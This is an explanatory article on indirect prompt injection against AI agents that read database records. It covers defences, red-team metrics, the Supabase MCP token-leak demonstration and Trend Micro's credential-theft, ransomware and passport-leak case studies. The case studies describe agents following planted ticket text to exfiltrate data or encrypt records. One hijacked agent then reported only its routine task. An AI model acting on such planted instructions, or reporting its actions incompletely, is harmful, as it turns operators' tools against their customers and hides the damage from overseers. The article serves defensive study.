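# Are AI agents that trust database records vulnerable to prompt injection? Evidence from red-team tests

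## How a database record can steer an agent, and how red teams measure it

In an indirect prompt injection attack, the attacker plants instructions in something that software running on a language model will read later, such as a web page, an email or a customer database entry, without having to prompt the model directly. The stakes are highest for agents, which are language models that can call tools, such as database queries or email, to carry out a task. If the planted instructions take effect, the attacker gains some use of those tools.

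*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) was an early description of the problem. It pointed out that when an application fetches documents for its model, whoever wrote those documents has also written part of the model's input. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake's group demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications built on GPT-4, and found that planted text could control whether and how the model called other services. Researchers have since used the same method against a coding assistant that read support tickets from a Supabase database.

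### From a ticket to a tool call

In a harmless case, a support manager at a software firm asks an agent to summarize the open tickets. The firm has given the agent a system prompt, the standing instructions that an agent's operator gives the model before any user request. This prompt contains a description of the firm, an instruction to keep summaries short, and the names of two tools, one that queries the ticket database and one that sends email.

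The model responds to the system prompt and the manager's request with a tool call, which is a request to run a tool with stated arguments. In this case, the request is to fetch every ticket whose status is "open". Ordinary software runs the query, and the database returns twelve rows, each with a date, a customer's name and whatever that customer typed into a web form. These rows are retrieved records, which are text that the agent fetches while working. The software adds them to the model's input, after the system prompt and the request, and runs the model again. The model then either writes the summary or makes another tool call.

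Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, divides the process of answering a question from a database into four steps: the system classifies the question, the model translates it into SQL (the standard language for database queries), the database runs the query, and the model summarises the result. The result goes straight into the prompt for the summary, so a record can influence the agent's wording and, if the agent can still act at that point, its actions.

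Suppose one of the twelve customers has written, with no ill intent, "please send a copy of my invoice to my new address". The manager wanted a summary, so the agent should report the request in a line, but it also has an email tool that could carry the request out. Support tickets consist largely of requests, so even without an attack, the agent has to distinguish the manager's requests, which it should act on, from the customers', which it should only describe. An attacker who files a ticket is trying to get the agent to act on the ticket's text as if it came from the manager.

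### Why the input has no hard boundary

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) represents the operation as *F*(*p* ‖ *d*), where *F* is the model, *p* is the prompt describing the task, *d* is the data the application adds, and ‖ means that the software joins the two texts end to end. The model receives one string of tokens, or word fragments, and uses all of them to compute which token is likely to come next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that the model therefore has no internal categories for "data" or "instruction" and only predicts the next token.

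The title of that article refers to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types query code into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query, which fixes the structure of the command before the user's text goes in, so the database cannot read that text as code. This works because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell the parts of a command from the values in it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that natural language has no such grammar and concludes that any enforced separation of instructions from data has to sit outside the model. The query that fetched the twelve tickets may have been safe from SQL injection, but that would not protect the model that reads the ticket text afterwards.

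Developers use special markers to separate the system prompt, the user's request and tool output, and they train models to give tool output the least authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how these labels affect a model's internal activations. The researchers wrapped identical web text in five kinds of label and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the activations. They then ran the classifier on an ordinary conversation about gardening. With the correct labels, it gave the model's own reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% without any labels and 85% when the whole conversation was relabelled as user text, so the result depended almost entirely on the style of the passages. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found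 the least confusion about the source of a text to 70% where it found the most.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented in a model that turns instructions and data into the same kind of internal representation without enforced separation. Such a model cannot reliably recover where a piece of text came from. Untrusted text also enters the computation that controls the output, and a finite training set cannot cover the endless ways of phrasing one instruction. The theorem does not establish how often attacks succeed. It would be consistent with a model that followed only one in 100,000 planted instructions, so the success rate has to be measured by experiment.

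### Where a defence can act

Three conditions, each acting at a different stage, affect whether an agent acts on a planted instruction: what the system prompt says, how much the agent trusts retrieved records, and whether anything checks the tool calls that follow.

In the system prompt, which the agent receives before it reads any tickets, the firm might write that ticket text is material to summarise and never a source of orders. This warning can make the agent less likely to follow instructions planted in a ticket, but it is only more text in the same input. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such warnings, along with delimiters and role labels, as useful practices that "do not create a hard security boundary".

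Here, trust means how far the text of a record changes what the agent does after reading it, which a tester can observe. An agent with zero trust would be useless, since it could not even report what a customer had written. The firm wants an agent that uses the facts in a ticket without following any instructions in it.

A tool-call check runs after the model has read the data and produced a call, but before the tool executes it. Some operators also put an incoming-data check between the database and the model to inspect retrieved content before the model acts on it. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes one that intercepts whatever a tool returns, runs several detectors over the text, and then blocks it, flags it, or quotes it in a distinct format. The check must be fast, because people won't use an interactive agent that pauses for seconds at every tool call. David C is wary of the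 simplest version, a list of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can always reword the text.

Permissions are a separate limit that holds whatever the model does. If the agent's database account can only read open tickets, no ticket can make the agent fetch the payroll table, because the database will reject the query. David C advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. The article also relays an idea, from an exchange between Simon Willison, who named prompt injection in 2022, and Baibhav Bista, that an agent's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. An agent that reads tickets from the public would then have no more power than a member of the public, which is safe but rather restrictive for a support desk that wants its agent to resolve tickets. Narrow permissions also don't stop the hijack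 itself, so an agent with read-only access could still give the manager a false summary.

### Rules, classifiers and anomaly detectors

Tool-call checks can compare a call with limits set in advance or with the agent's task. A fixed rule does the first, for example by allowing email only to addresses at the firm and queries only to the ticket table. Text in a ticket can't change the rule, but the rule allows every harmful call that stays within the limits. A classifier of dangerous calls, often a second language model, judges whether a call fits the task. If the user asked for a summary, the classifier might block an email even to a permitted colleague, because the request gives no reason to send one. The classifier is vulnerable, though, because the call it reads may contain the attacker's text.

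Anomaly detection flags calls that are unlike the agent's normal or expected behaviour, so it needs no description of danger. *TraceAegis* (2025) defines the task as a function that takes an agent's path through a job and labels it normal or abnormal. The function uses the order of the tool calls and their inputs and outputs, which an operator can record at a network gateway without seeing the model's prompts or reasoning. Anomaly detection can miss harmful calls that look routine. For example, an email agent that marks a message as read is doing its ordinary job, even if the message was about an urgent deadline that an attacker wanted the user to miss. Anomaly detection is also likely to flag legitimate requests, such as the manager's first request for an unusual report.

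*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a design that combines all these methods. Rules limit the scope of calls, and a language model reviews flagged calls. The model's prompt warns that the arguments may contain an attacker's words, and any error leaves the flag in place. An optional anomaly detector uses the last 20 events to compute 2*T* + 7 numbers for an agent with *T* tools: how often the agent used each tool, how varied each tool's arguments were, four statistics on the timing of calls, and three on the recent trend in the system's own verdicts. The anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance of these numbers from their usual average, which accounts for how much each number normally varies and how they vary together.

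There is still little research on anomaly detection. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, a review from August 2026, found no approach in the literature it covered that directly addressed the problem at the execution level, although *TraceAegis*, published ten months earlier, attempts to do so.

### How a red-team test works

A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a widely used framework for doing this with agents. Each test case has a user task, an injection point where an outsider could plausibly place text, an attacker's goal, and a success check. In the ticket example, the user task is the summary and the injection point is the message field of one ticket. The attacker's goal might be to get a customer's details sent to an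 outside address, and the success check would be whether the outbox contains that message.

*AgentDojo* simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank. In each environment, it pairs every user task with every attacker goal, for a total of 629 cases from 97 user tasks and 27 goals. It uses code to check the state of the simulated environment and determine whether the attacker succeeded. It doesn't use a language model as judge because text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

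Judges can be wrong even when they haven't been hijacked. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreaks, where users try to extract forbidden answers from a model. One type of attack was counted as successful on 96.0% of requests when a program checked only for refusal phrases, but on 2.7% when a language model graded the answers. Checking whether an email was sent is much more reliable.

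The framework also runs each user task with no attack present, because an agent that did nothing would score perfectly on security. Debenedetti and colleagues found that among 2024 models, the more capable ones tended to be easier to attack. They suggested that weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even after the injection had worked. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect the model's incompetence.

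Every test also has a threat model, meaning what it assumes the attacker knows, controls and may try. The most important assumption is whether the attacker can revise the attack. A fixed attack set is a list that testers replay against each new model. It is easy to run and repeat, but developers can train against well-known attacks. An adaptive attacker revises the attack after seeing how the model or defence responds. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers. Attack success rates exceeded 90% for most of the defences, whereas most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

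*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes tests on an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. Red teamers then developed new attacks against that model on some of the user tasks and tried them on others that they had held back. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. Because the test tasks were new, the increase came from fitting the attack to the model, not from repeated tries at the same task.

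*BrowseSafe++* (2026) found the same gap in current models when it tested agents running seven models on 1,024 web tasks. Fixed injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. When the injections could be revised over up to 64 attempts per task, success ranged from 30.66% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5 to 95.41% for Moonshot's Kimi K2. Some of that increase must come from having 64 chances instead of one, and the test design cannot separate this from the effect of revision. Success also depended on the attacker's goal. Against Sonnet 5, adapted attacks succeeded on 40.57% of tasks when they aimed only to corrupt the agent's answer and on 7.90% when they had to change something in the application.

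### What an attack success rate counts

Publications calculate attack success rates differently. The rate per attempt is the share of attempts that succeed. The rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, so it depends heavily on how many attempts people make. The rate within *k* attempts is the rate per scenario with the number of attempts fixed at *k*.

An agent can look much more vulnerable when results are counted by scenario rather than by attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition to hijack agents. Attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but at least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios, or 35%.

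Simple arithmetic connects one attempt with many. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A 1% success rate per ticket is therefore a serious risk if anyone can file 100 tickets.

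Real attempts are not independent in this way, partly because scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose the attacker has a 2% chance per attempt in half of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in about 43% of scenarios, and further attempts can't raise that figure above 50%. Each failure is evidence that the scenario is a hard one, which lowers the expected chance that the next attempt will succeed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, saw this effect in jailbreak tests. Across most of the settings they tried, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20%, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses varied a good deal, because the chances of success were distributed differently among requests in different settings.

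Two sets of results show how much the formula can overestimate. CAISI repeated attacks on five goals 25 times each. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan that allowed up to 100 attempts.

| Test | Success at one attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula gives | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | almost 100% | 80% |
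| The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a better curve, again for jailbreaks. It lets the chance of success vary from goal to goal according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of goals still not reached after *N* attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^(−α), where α describes how many goals are very hard. This decline is much slower than the exponential one in the simple formula. With α = 0.4, a value from one of the paper's simulations, making ten times as many attempts still leaves about 40% of the remaining goals unreached. The ranking of attack methods can also change with the number of attempts. In one of the paper's experiments,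 a method that was behind after one attempt had overtaken its rival by the fifteenth.

The other reason is that people learn between attempts. An adaptive attacker's tenth try may have a far better chance than the first, and the formula will then give too low a figure. For several models in the competition, Dziemian and colleagues saw successes become more frequent at some point between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because contestants had found an effective strategy and reused it. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack, and an operator who notices the early failures can stop the attacker before the *k*th attempt.

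## A coding assistant that read support tickets from a Supabase database

Supabase hosts databases for web and mobile applications. It also provides an MCP server, which is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common connection standard. Developers can use this server to connect the AI assistant in their code editor to a Supabase database, then ask the assistant in plain English to look up or change data.

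In mid-2025, the security firm General Analysis showed that a support ticket could make a coding assistant leak private data from a Supabase database. The firm staged the attack on a test system and did not report a breach at a real company. Simon Willison's *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* quotes the central steps of the firm's account and explains why they worked.

### How the data got out

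The test system was a customer-support application. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* describes what its three kinds of user could do. Customers wrote tickets through a public form, and the database let them create only their own tickets and messages. Support staff could read and answer tickets but could not access sensitive tables. The developer worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. The assistant connected to the database through Supabase's MCP server using `service_role`, a role with full access.

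The attacker, acting as a customer, filed a ticket instructing the assistant to read a private table of integration tokens, which are credentials for connecting an application to other services, and to post the contents as a new message in the same ticket. When the developer later asked Cursor to list the latest tickets, the assistant queried the database, received the attacker's message along with the rest, and followed the instructions. Customers can see the messages in their own tickets, so the attacker could then read the tokens on the support page.

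Pomerium describes this as a confused deputy problem, a computer security term for a case where someone with little authority tricks a program into misusing its greater authority. The danger came from using an agent with a developer's access to read text that anyone could write. The same ticket would have been much less dangerous if support staff had handled it, because their role could not open the token table.

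General Analysis showed that this kind of leak is possible with a popular editor and Supabase's own server, even when the attacker has only the access that every customer has. But a single success doesn't establish how often the attack works. Even if the researchers succeeded on their only attempt, a 95% confidence interval for the chance of success per attempt would run from 2.5% to 100%, and researchers seldom publish failed demonstrations. The risk in practice also depends on two things a demonstration can't measure: how many developers give an assistant full access to a database that strangers can write to, and how many attackers try to exploit it.

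### Instructions, access and approval

The server apparently passed the ticket text to the model with no warning attached. Supabase later began wrapping query results in one, and one of its engineers reported that the published attacks then stopped working. This implies that General Analysis had attacked the earlier version.

The assistant could also read and write every table in the database, although listing the latest tickets required only read access to the ticket tables. A role limited to that access would have let it carry out the developer's request but not the attacker's.

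The third condition, a check on the tool calls, is a little harder to assess. Cursor and most other MCP clients (the programs that connect an agent to an MCP server) ask the user to approve each tool call before it runs, according to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025). So the tokens could leak only if someone approved the calls or had set the editor to run them without asking. Supabase recommends leaving approval on but warns that users get tired of it and that part of a call may be off screen when they approve it. A developer who has asked for tickets expects to see database queries and could easily approve a second and third without reading the SQL.

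Someone who did read the SQL would have had a good chance of stopping the attack, because listing tickets doesn't require querying a table of credentials or writing a new message to a customer. A program can also check whether a query fits the job, at least where someone has written down which tables each job requires. Tansive, which makes a tool for enforcing such rules, replayed the attack with limits on the SQL that an agent could run, and the limits blocked it. A support engineer's agent could use only the two ticket tables, and an application developer's agent could use every table except the one with the tokens.

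This is a fairly easy test, though, because Tansive knew in advance which table the attack would target. The support engineer's rule would still let an agent read one customer's messages and insert them into another customer's ticket, since both actions use only permitted tables. If customers had put passwords or medical details in their messages, those might have been just as valuable to an attacker.

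### Why row-level security gave no protection

The application did have access rules, set through row-level security. This feature of Postgres, the database system that Supabase uses, lets a developer attach rules called policies to a table. Supabase's *Row Level Security* compares a policy to an extra WHERE clause, the part of a SQL query that filters rows, added to every query on that table. If a policy limits customers to their own tickets and a customer's browser requests all the tickets, the database returns only that customer's. The filter runs inside the database, so it applies even if the programmer leaves it out of a query.

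In symbols, suppose that a table holds a set of rows *R*, that *q*(*r*) is true for the rows a query asks for, and that π(*u*, *r*) is true when the policy lets user *u* see row *r*. An ordinary user's query then returns

{ *r* ∈ *R* : *q*(*r*) and π(*u*, *r*) }.

The database makes an exception for `service_role`, which is meant for trusted code on a server. For that role it leaves out the policy and returns

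{ *r* ∈ *R* : *q*(*r*) }.

The assistant's query for the tokens was of the second kind, so no policy applied to it. The more basic problem is that *u* stands for the identity behind the database connection, and neither formula has a variable for the person whose text led to the query. The attacker wrote the instruction, but the database treated the query as the developer's because it came through the developer's connection.

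At the last step, row-level security worked normally and let the attacker read the tokens, because the assistant had copied them into a message in the attacker's own ticket, which the attacker was allowed to see.

Supabase objected to the claim that its MCP server "bypasses" row-level security. It says the database still enforces every policy, but the server may run with higher privileges, as it did here. This describes the software correctly, since the exemption belongs to the role and would apply to any program that used it. But it does little to defend a set-up that gave a role exempt from the policies to a program that follows instructions from strangers.

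Row-level security can limit the damage from prompt injection if the agent connects under a restricted role. If the assistant had processed the ticket under the attacker's own customer role, it could have read only what the attacker could already see. Under the support staff's role, the tokens would have been safe, but other customers' tickets might still have leaked. However, developers want the assistant to create tables, change schemas and debug other people's data, and a restricted role gets in the way of that work.

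### The lethal trifecta

On 16 June 2025, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison described three conditions that together let an attacker use an agent to steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent that meets all three can read an attacker's instructions, fetch private data and send it to the attacker. Users often combine the three by accident when they connect several tools that each seem safe alone. Supabase's MCP server provided all three by itself. GitHub's had done the same in an earlier case, where an agent could read public issues, open private code repositories and publish what it found in a pull request (a proposed code change).

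The Supabase demonstration is a good test of the idea, because removing any one element would have stopped the theft.

If the database had contained no private data, only invented tokens and customers, the assistant might still have followed the planted instructions, but the attacker would have gained nothing of value. Developers can get this protection by connecting the assistant to a development copy with fake data. Such a copy would normally contain no tickets from real customers either, so the attacker's instructions wouldn't reach the assistant. However, the developer couldn't use the assistant to look into a real customer's problem.

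Removing the untrusted content is harder, because the developer asked the agent to read tickets. Avoiding the ticket tables would not be enough, since customers also fill in names, addresses and other fields that an agent might read during an unrelated task. Supabase recommends an alternative called CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tool calls. A quarantined model processes the untrusted data, and a separate privileged model controls what the system does. Only people who build the whole agent can use this design, so it isn't an option for a developer who installs Cursor and connects it to a database.

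The third element, a way to send data out, is the easiest to remove. In read-only mode, the MCP server runs its SQL as a database user that cannot write, so the assistant could have read the tokens but not inserted them into the ticket. Willison notes that this blocks the route used in the demonstration. But any tool that can make a web request, load an image or show the user a link can also send data out, and a coding assistant may well have such a tool from another source. Supabase does not control what else is connected to the agent, so it cannot guarantee that the third element is missing.

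Willison has collected dozens of similar attacks on products from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others. He reports that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the agent's way of sending data out, which supports the idea that this is the most practical element of the trifecta to remove. The trifecta covers only data theft, though. To delete a table, an attacker needs only an agent that reads untrusted text and can write to the database.

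### Supabase's changes to the server

A Supabase engineer who worked on the MCP server responded in a public discussion of the demonstration. The engineer said that a few weeks earlier the team had changed its documentation to encourage read-only use, wrapped all SQL results in text that discourages the model from following instructions in the data, and written tests to confirm that the attack failed even on less capable models. The engineer also complained that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's disclosure process or answered its messages.

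The model receives the warning in the tool's description, before it makes a query, and again in the results. PolicyLayer's *execute_sql* reproduces the description, which warns that the tool may return untrusted user data and that the model should not follow instructions in that data.

The engineer said these changes made attacks significantly less likely to succeed, even against weaker models such as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, and that the attacks in the published posts stopped working. But the engineer called the changes mitigations, described prompt injection as generally unsolved, and said any database with private data remained at risk.

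That caution seems right. The tests replayed known attacks, and Nasr and colleagues' work on 12 published defences shows that such results can be badly misleading once an attacker adapts. Supabase chose weaker models because it considered them more susceptible, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. A weak model that fails to copy the tokens may have tried to follow the instruction and got the SQL wrong, a failure that Debenedetti and colleagues suspected in weaker models. The engineer gave no success rates, so the size of the improvement is unknown. A later test of a customer-records agent measured the effect of a comparable warning.

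Willison is suspicious of products advertised as catching, say, 95% of attacks, and regards 95% as a failing grade in web security. If 5% of attacks got past a filter and attempts were independent, a customer who filed 20 tickets, each containing an attack, would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

Read-only mode is a firmer limit because the database enforces it whatever the model does, but developers have to turn it on. In its 2026 instructions for the server, Supabase recommends using read-only mode and restricting the server to one project. The links its dashboard generates include both settings, but the sample configuration in the instructions includes neither. A developer who copied it unchanged would give the assistant write access to every project in the organization.

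### Supabase's advice on production data

*Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* reports that by September 2025, Supabase had wrapped results in warnings and experimented with language-model classifiers to spot dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. The company's main recommendation was that developers never connect an agent directly to production data (a running application's live data) and instead use development databases, staging copies or anonymized data.

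The post's author admits wanting at first to dispute the demonstration's set-up, which no security team would have approved, but then realized that many people who build applications with AI have no security team or separate development database and work directly on the live database. This concession about the threat model is useful because it comes from a company with an interest in calling the scenario unrealistic. However, it is an impression of how customers work, not supported by figures.

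Supabase also said there had been no reports of a customer's data leaking through MCP. This is some evidence against widespread attacks, but it isn't strong, because a victim might never notice an attack like this one. The database would record permitted queries from a legitimate role. The statement also covers only the server's first months, since Supabase had released it in April.

On 3 October 2025, Supabase (2025) launched a hosted version of the server, which made it easier to connect agents such as ChatGPT and Claude. The company repeated that the server was for development and shouldn't be connected to production databases. Developers could now remove whole groups of tools, but they still had to grant all permissions or none when authorizing an agent. Supabase said it was working on more fine-grained permissions.

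Supabase has since relaxed its advice. An earlier 2026 version of its documentation told developers not to connect to production, and to use read-only mode if they had to work with real data. A later version, which Snap's cloud service republishes, allows a connection to a production project when the task requires evidence from it. In that case, developers should restrict the server to that project, use read-only mode, limit the tools, make the narrowest query that can answer the question, and keep secrets and unrelated personal data out of prompts. This is probably closer to what developers do anyway, but it again gives the agent access to real private data and text written by real customers, so the main protection left is that the agent has no way to send the data out.

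The later version also describes a new check on tool calls. When the server detects destructive SQL, it can pause and ask the user to confirm, provided the user's editor supports such requests. This probably wouldn't have stopped the General Analysis attack, which read one table and added a row to another without destroying anything. Supabase warns that the check may miss destructive operations and that some editors can answer the confirmation request automatically.

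Human approval is becoming less common. A 2026 entry in Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* reports that Anthropic made auto mode the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, on several subscription plans. Supabase's documentation now advises developers whose agents run unattended to approve only read-only tools in advance, and to have the agent stop and report a recommendation whenever its next step would write data.

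## Trend Micro's tests of agents connected to databases

In the Supabase demonstration, a developer asked the assistant for the tickets and could have seen the calls it then made. Trend Micro has tested agents that work with less supervision, including one that ran on a timer with nobody watching. It built all of these agents itself, in two rounds of work in 2025 and 2026. Like the Supabase demonstration, the tests don't show how many companies run such agents.

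### Pandora

For a study that Trend Micro published in May 2025, Park built Pandora, a test agent that answers questions by querying a database. The sample database, Chinook, stood in for an application with both customers' own records and restricted company data. Park used Pandora to examine three weaknesses. One was in SQL generation, where a user could trick the agent into querying restricted tables, such as employee records. Another was vector-store poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in a store that the agent searches by similarity of meaning, so the text turns up when other people ask about related subjects.

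The remaining weakness was an instruction stored in an ordinary record. In Park's scenario, a customer service representative asked for a summary of a customer's purchases. The database returned the purchase record, including a field the customer had filled in, such as feedback or delivery instructions. An attacker had planted an instruction in that field. Instead of summarising the record, the model wrote an email and sent it to the company's staff. The email looked like a notice from the IT security team and linked to a malicious site. People tend to trust messages from inside their own company, so one customer record could help an attacker steal staff passwords.

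The attack depended on an email tool that the agent didn't need to write summaries. Park's article gives no success rate or number of attempts, so Pandora, like the Supabase demonstration, shows only that such an attack can happen.

A month later, Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* described an SQL injection flaw in Anthropic's MCP server for SQLite, a small database system. In the worked example, a company screens new tickets for prompt injection while they are pending, and its agent handles only tickets marked "open". The flaw lets an attacker create a ticket that is already marked "open", so it skips the screening. The agent trusts the label, follows the planted instruction and emails a file of customer data to the attacker. Screening incoming data doesn't help if records can get into the database another way.

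Trend Micro reported the flaw to Anthropic on 11 June 2025. Anthropic replied that the server was an archived demonstration and the flaw was "out of scope". It had labelled the code a reference implementation not meant for production, though people had already copied it more than 5,000 times.

### Three agents turned against their operators

Park's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* (May 2026) introduced the term "return-to-tool" for an indirect prompt injection that makes an agent use its authorised tools against the people it serves. The name alludes to return-oriented programming, an older attack that strings together pieces of code already present in a program. Park calls return-to-tool a new class of attack, but the definition also fits the attack on the Supabase assistant, and Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that planted text could control a model's calls.

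*Pwning Agentic AI Part II*, which Trend Micro published under its TrendAI name, contains three case studies. In one, a support agent read tickets from a PostgreSQL database and answered them in comments that customers could see. Its database account could also read a table of authentication tokens, session tokens and API keys. The agent connected through an MCP server that was supposed to allow only reading. After reading a malicious ticket, it made two tool calls, one to fetch the credentials and one to write them into the comments, where the attacker could collect them. The attack stole credentials, as in the Supabase demonstration, and the read-only limit failed to prevent it.

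This set-up is odd because an agent whose job is to post comments presumably has some permitted way to write them. The stolen credentials could have gone out that way even if the read-only limit had held.

The second case was a ransomware attack. The agent's only task was to read new tickets and set their priority, and a scheduled job started it without human involvement. The agent ran in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Its account could write to the whole database, although its task required changing only one field. A malicious ticket led the agent to encrypt every customer's email address with a passphrase the attacker had chosen. Customers could then no longer log in or reset their passwords, and the company's automatic emails to them failed.

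No control restricted the agent's access to the customer table. Afterwards, the agent finished its assigned task and reported only that it had set the ticket's priority, so an operator reading its messages would have noticed nothing wrong. The data might still have been recoverable, because investigators can sometimes extract the passphrase from PostgreSQL's log of changes.

Acting as an adaptive attacker, TrendAI went through seven versions of this attack, written with help from ChatGPT, before it worked reliably. The finished attack also worked in two other agent programs and on five more models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All six models date from 2024 or 2025. TrendAI accepts that newer models may refuse this wording but expects other wordings to succeed.

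The last agent processed passports for a bank's identity checks. A customer uploaded an image, ordinary software converted it to text, and the agent, running in Claude Code, picked out fields such as the name and date of birth and saved them to an SQLite database. The customer then confirmed the details on a web page. Customers could see only their own records, but the agent could read and write all records. Text hidden in a passport image led the agent to copy other customers' passport details into the attacker's record, and the confirmation page displayed them. The operator had relied on the agent's task being limited to filling in a fixed list of fields, but nothing checked that their contents came from the passport being processed.

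This is the only case that TrendAI tested at scale. It generated 200 attack texts and tried each on 13 models, for 2,600 runs, but published no overall success rate. Park's article announced an attack "reproduced across 13 frontier models". The second article gives a fuller account and makes a weaker claim, that most major vendors had at least one model that leaked some or all of the data on at least one of the 200 texts. Park names four vendors: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. If those were all of them, three successes in 2,600 runs, or about 0.1%, would make the claim true. The real number is probably much higher, since TrendAI charted the outcomes by model and text, but the claim could be true at almost any success rate per attempt.

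### Why the read-only connection could write

The server in the first case tried to enforce its limit through a transaction, a group of commands that a database handles as a unit. The server opened a read-only transaction before running the agent's query and cancelled the transaction afterwards. PostgreSQL blocks changes inside a read-only transaction. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) confirmed that a simple command to delete all the tables failed.

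However, the limit applied only inside the transaction, and the server did not stop a specially written query from the agent from leaving it. After that, the database applied only the permissions of the account used for the connection, which in TrendAI's test included permission to write data.

An account without write permission would have been much safer, because the database checks an account's permissions on every command, inside or outside a transaction. Supabase's read-only mode uses such an account. Datadog Security Labs also recommends one, but notes that it would not have fixed everything, because the server reused connections between calls and one user could change a setting that made other users' queries fail. The full fix keeps the agent's text inside the transaction and discards the connection after each call.

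TrendAI describes the flaw as dormant until an AI agent triggered it. This is a strange description, because an MCP server exists to connect agents to other systems. Datadog Security Labs treats it as an ordinary SQL injection flaw, and in its example an attacker asks a chatbot to run the harmful query, without using a planted record. TrendAI's contribution was to show that the attacker doesn't need to talk to the agent.

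TrendAI found the flaw by asking Cursor, running a Claude Sonnet model, to look for weaknesses in the server. Cursor first reported that access was read-only, and found the flaw only when the researchers asked whether it was sure. An operator who relied on the server's description, or on a quick AI review of the code, would also have wrongly believed that access was read-only.

### Would anything have raised an alert?

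Park gives the example of a company that finds its authentication tokens in a public comment thread, and adds, "No alerts were fired and nothing is out of policy." Park argues that every call uses the agent's own credentials and approved tools, so the logs contain only routine operations. TrendAI says the same of all three case studies.

This is partly wrong for the agent that answered tickets, because the operator's policy barred it from writing through that connection and it did so anyway. In the other two cases, the accounts did permit every call, but TrendAI had given them far more access than the jobs required.

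Tighter permission rules could have caught all three attacks. TrendAI's guide to defences, *Pwning Agentic AI Part III*, proposes a suitable limit for each agent. A detector that compares an agent's calls with the user's request could also have flagged the attacks, because all three involved calls that the task gave no reason to make.

| Agent's task | Narrower permission proposed by TrendAI | Mismatch between calls and task |
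|---|---|---|
| Answer tickets | No access to the token table | Answering a ticket doesn't require reading credentials |
| Set ticket priorities | Write access to the priority field only | Setting a priority doesn't require changing customers' email addresses |
| Extract passport details | Access only to the current customer's rows | Processing one passport doesn't require reading other people's |

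The passport agent is the hardest to confine because it has to read and write the passport table. Restricting which tables it can access doesn't help, so TrendAI recommends row-level security instead. As the Supabase case showed, that works only if the database can identify which customer the agent is acting for.

TrendAI did not test whether a detector could have spotted the mismatches. It reports no tool-call check in any of the three set-ups, so the absence of alerts is not evidence that such checks fail. The claim holds for monitoring that checks only whether an account is allowed to make a call. It is a guess for detectors that also take the task into account, although Anthropic has tested checks on its own agents' tool calls.

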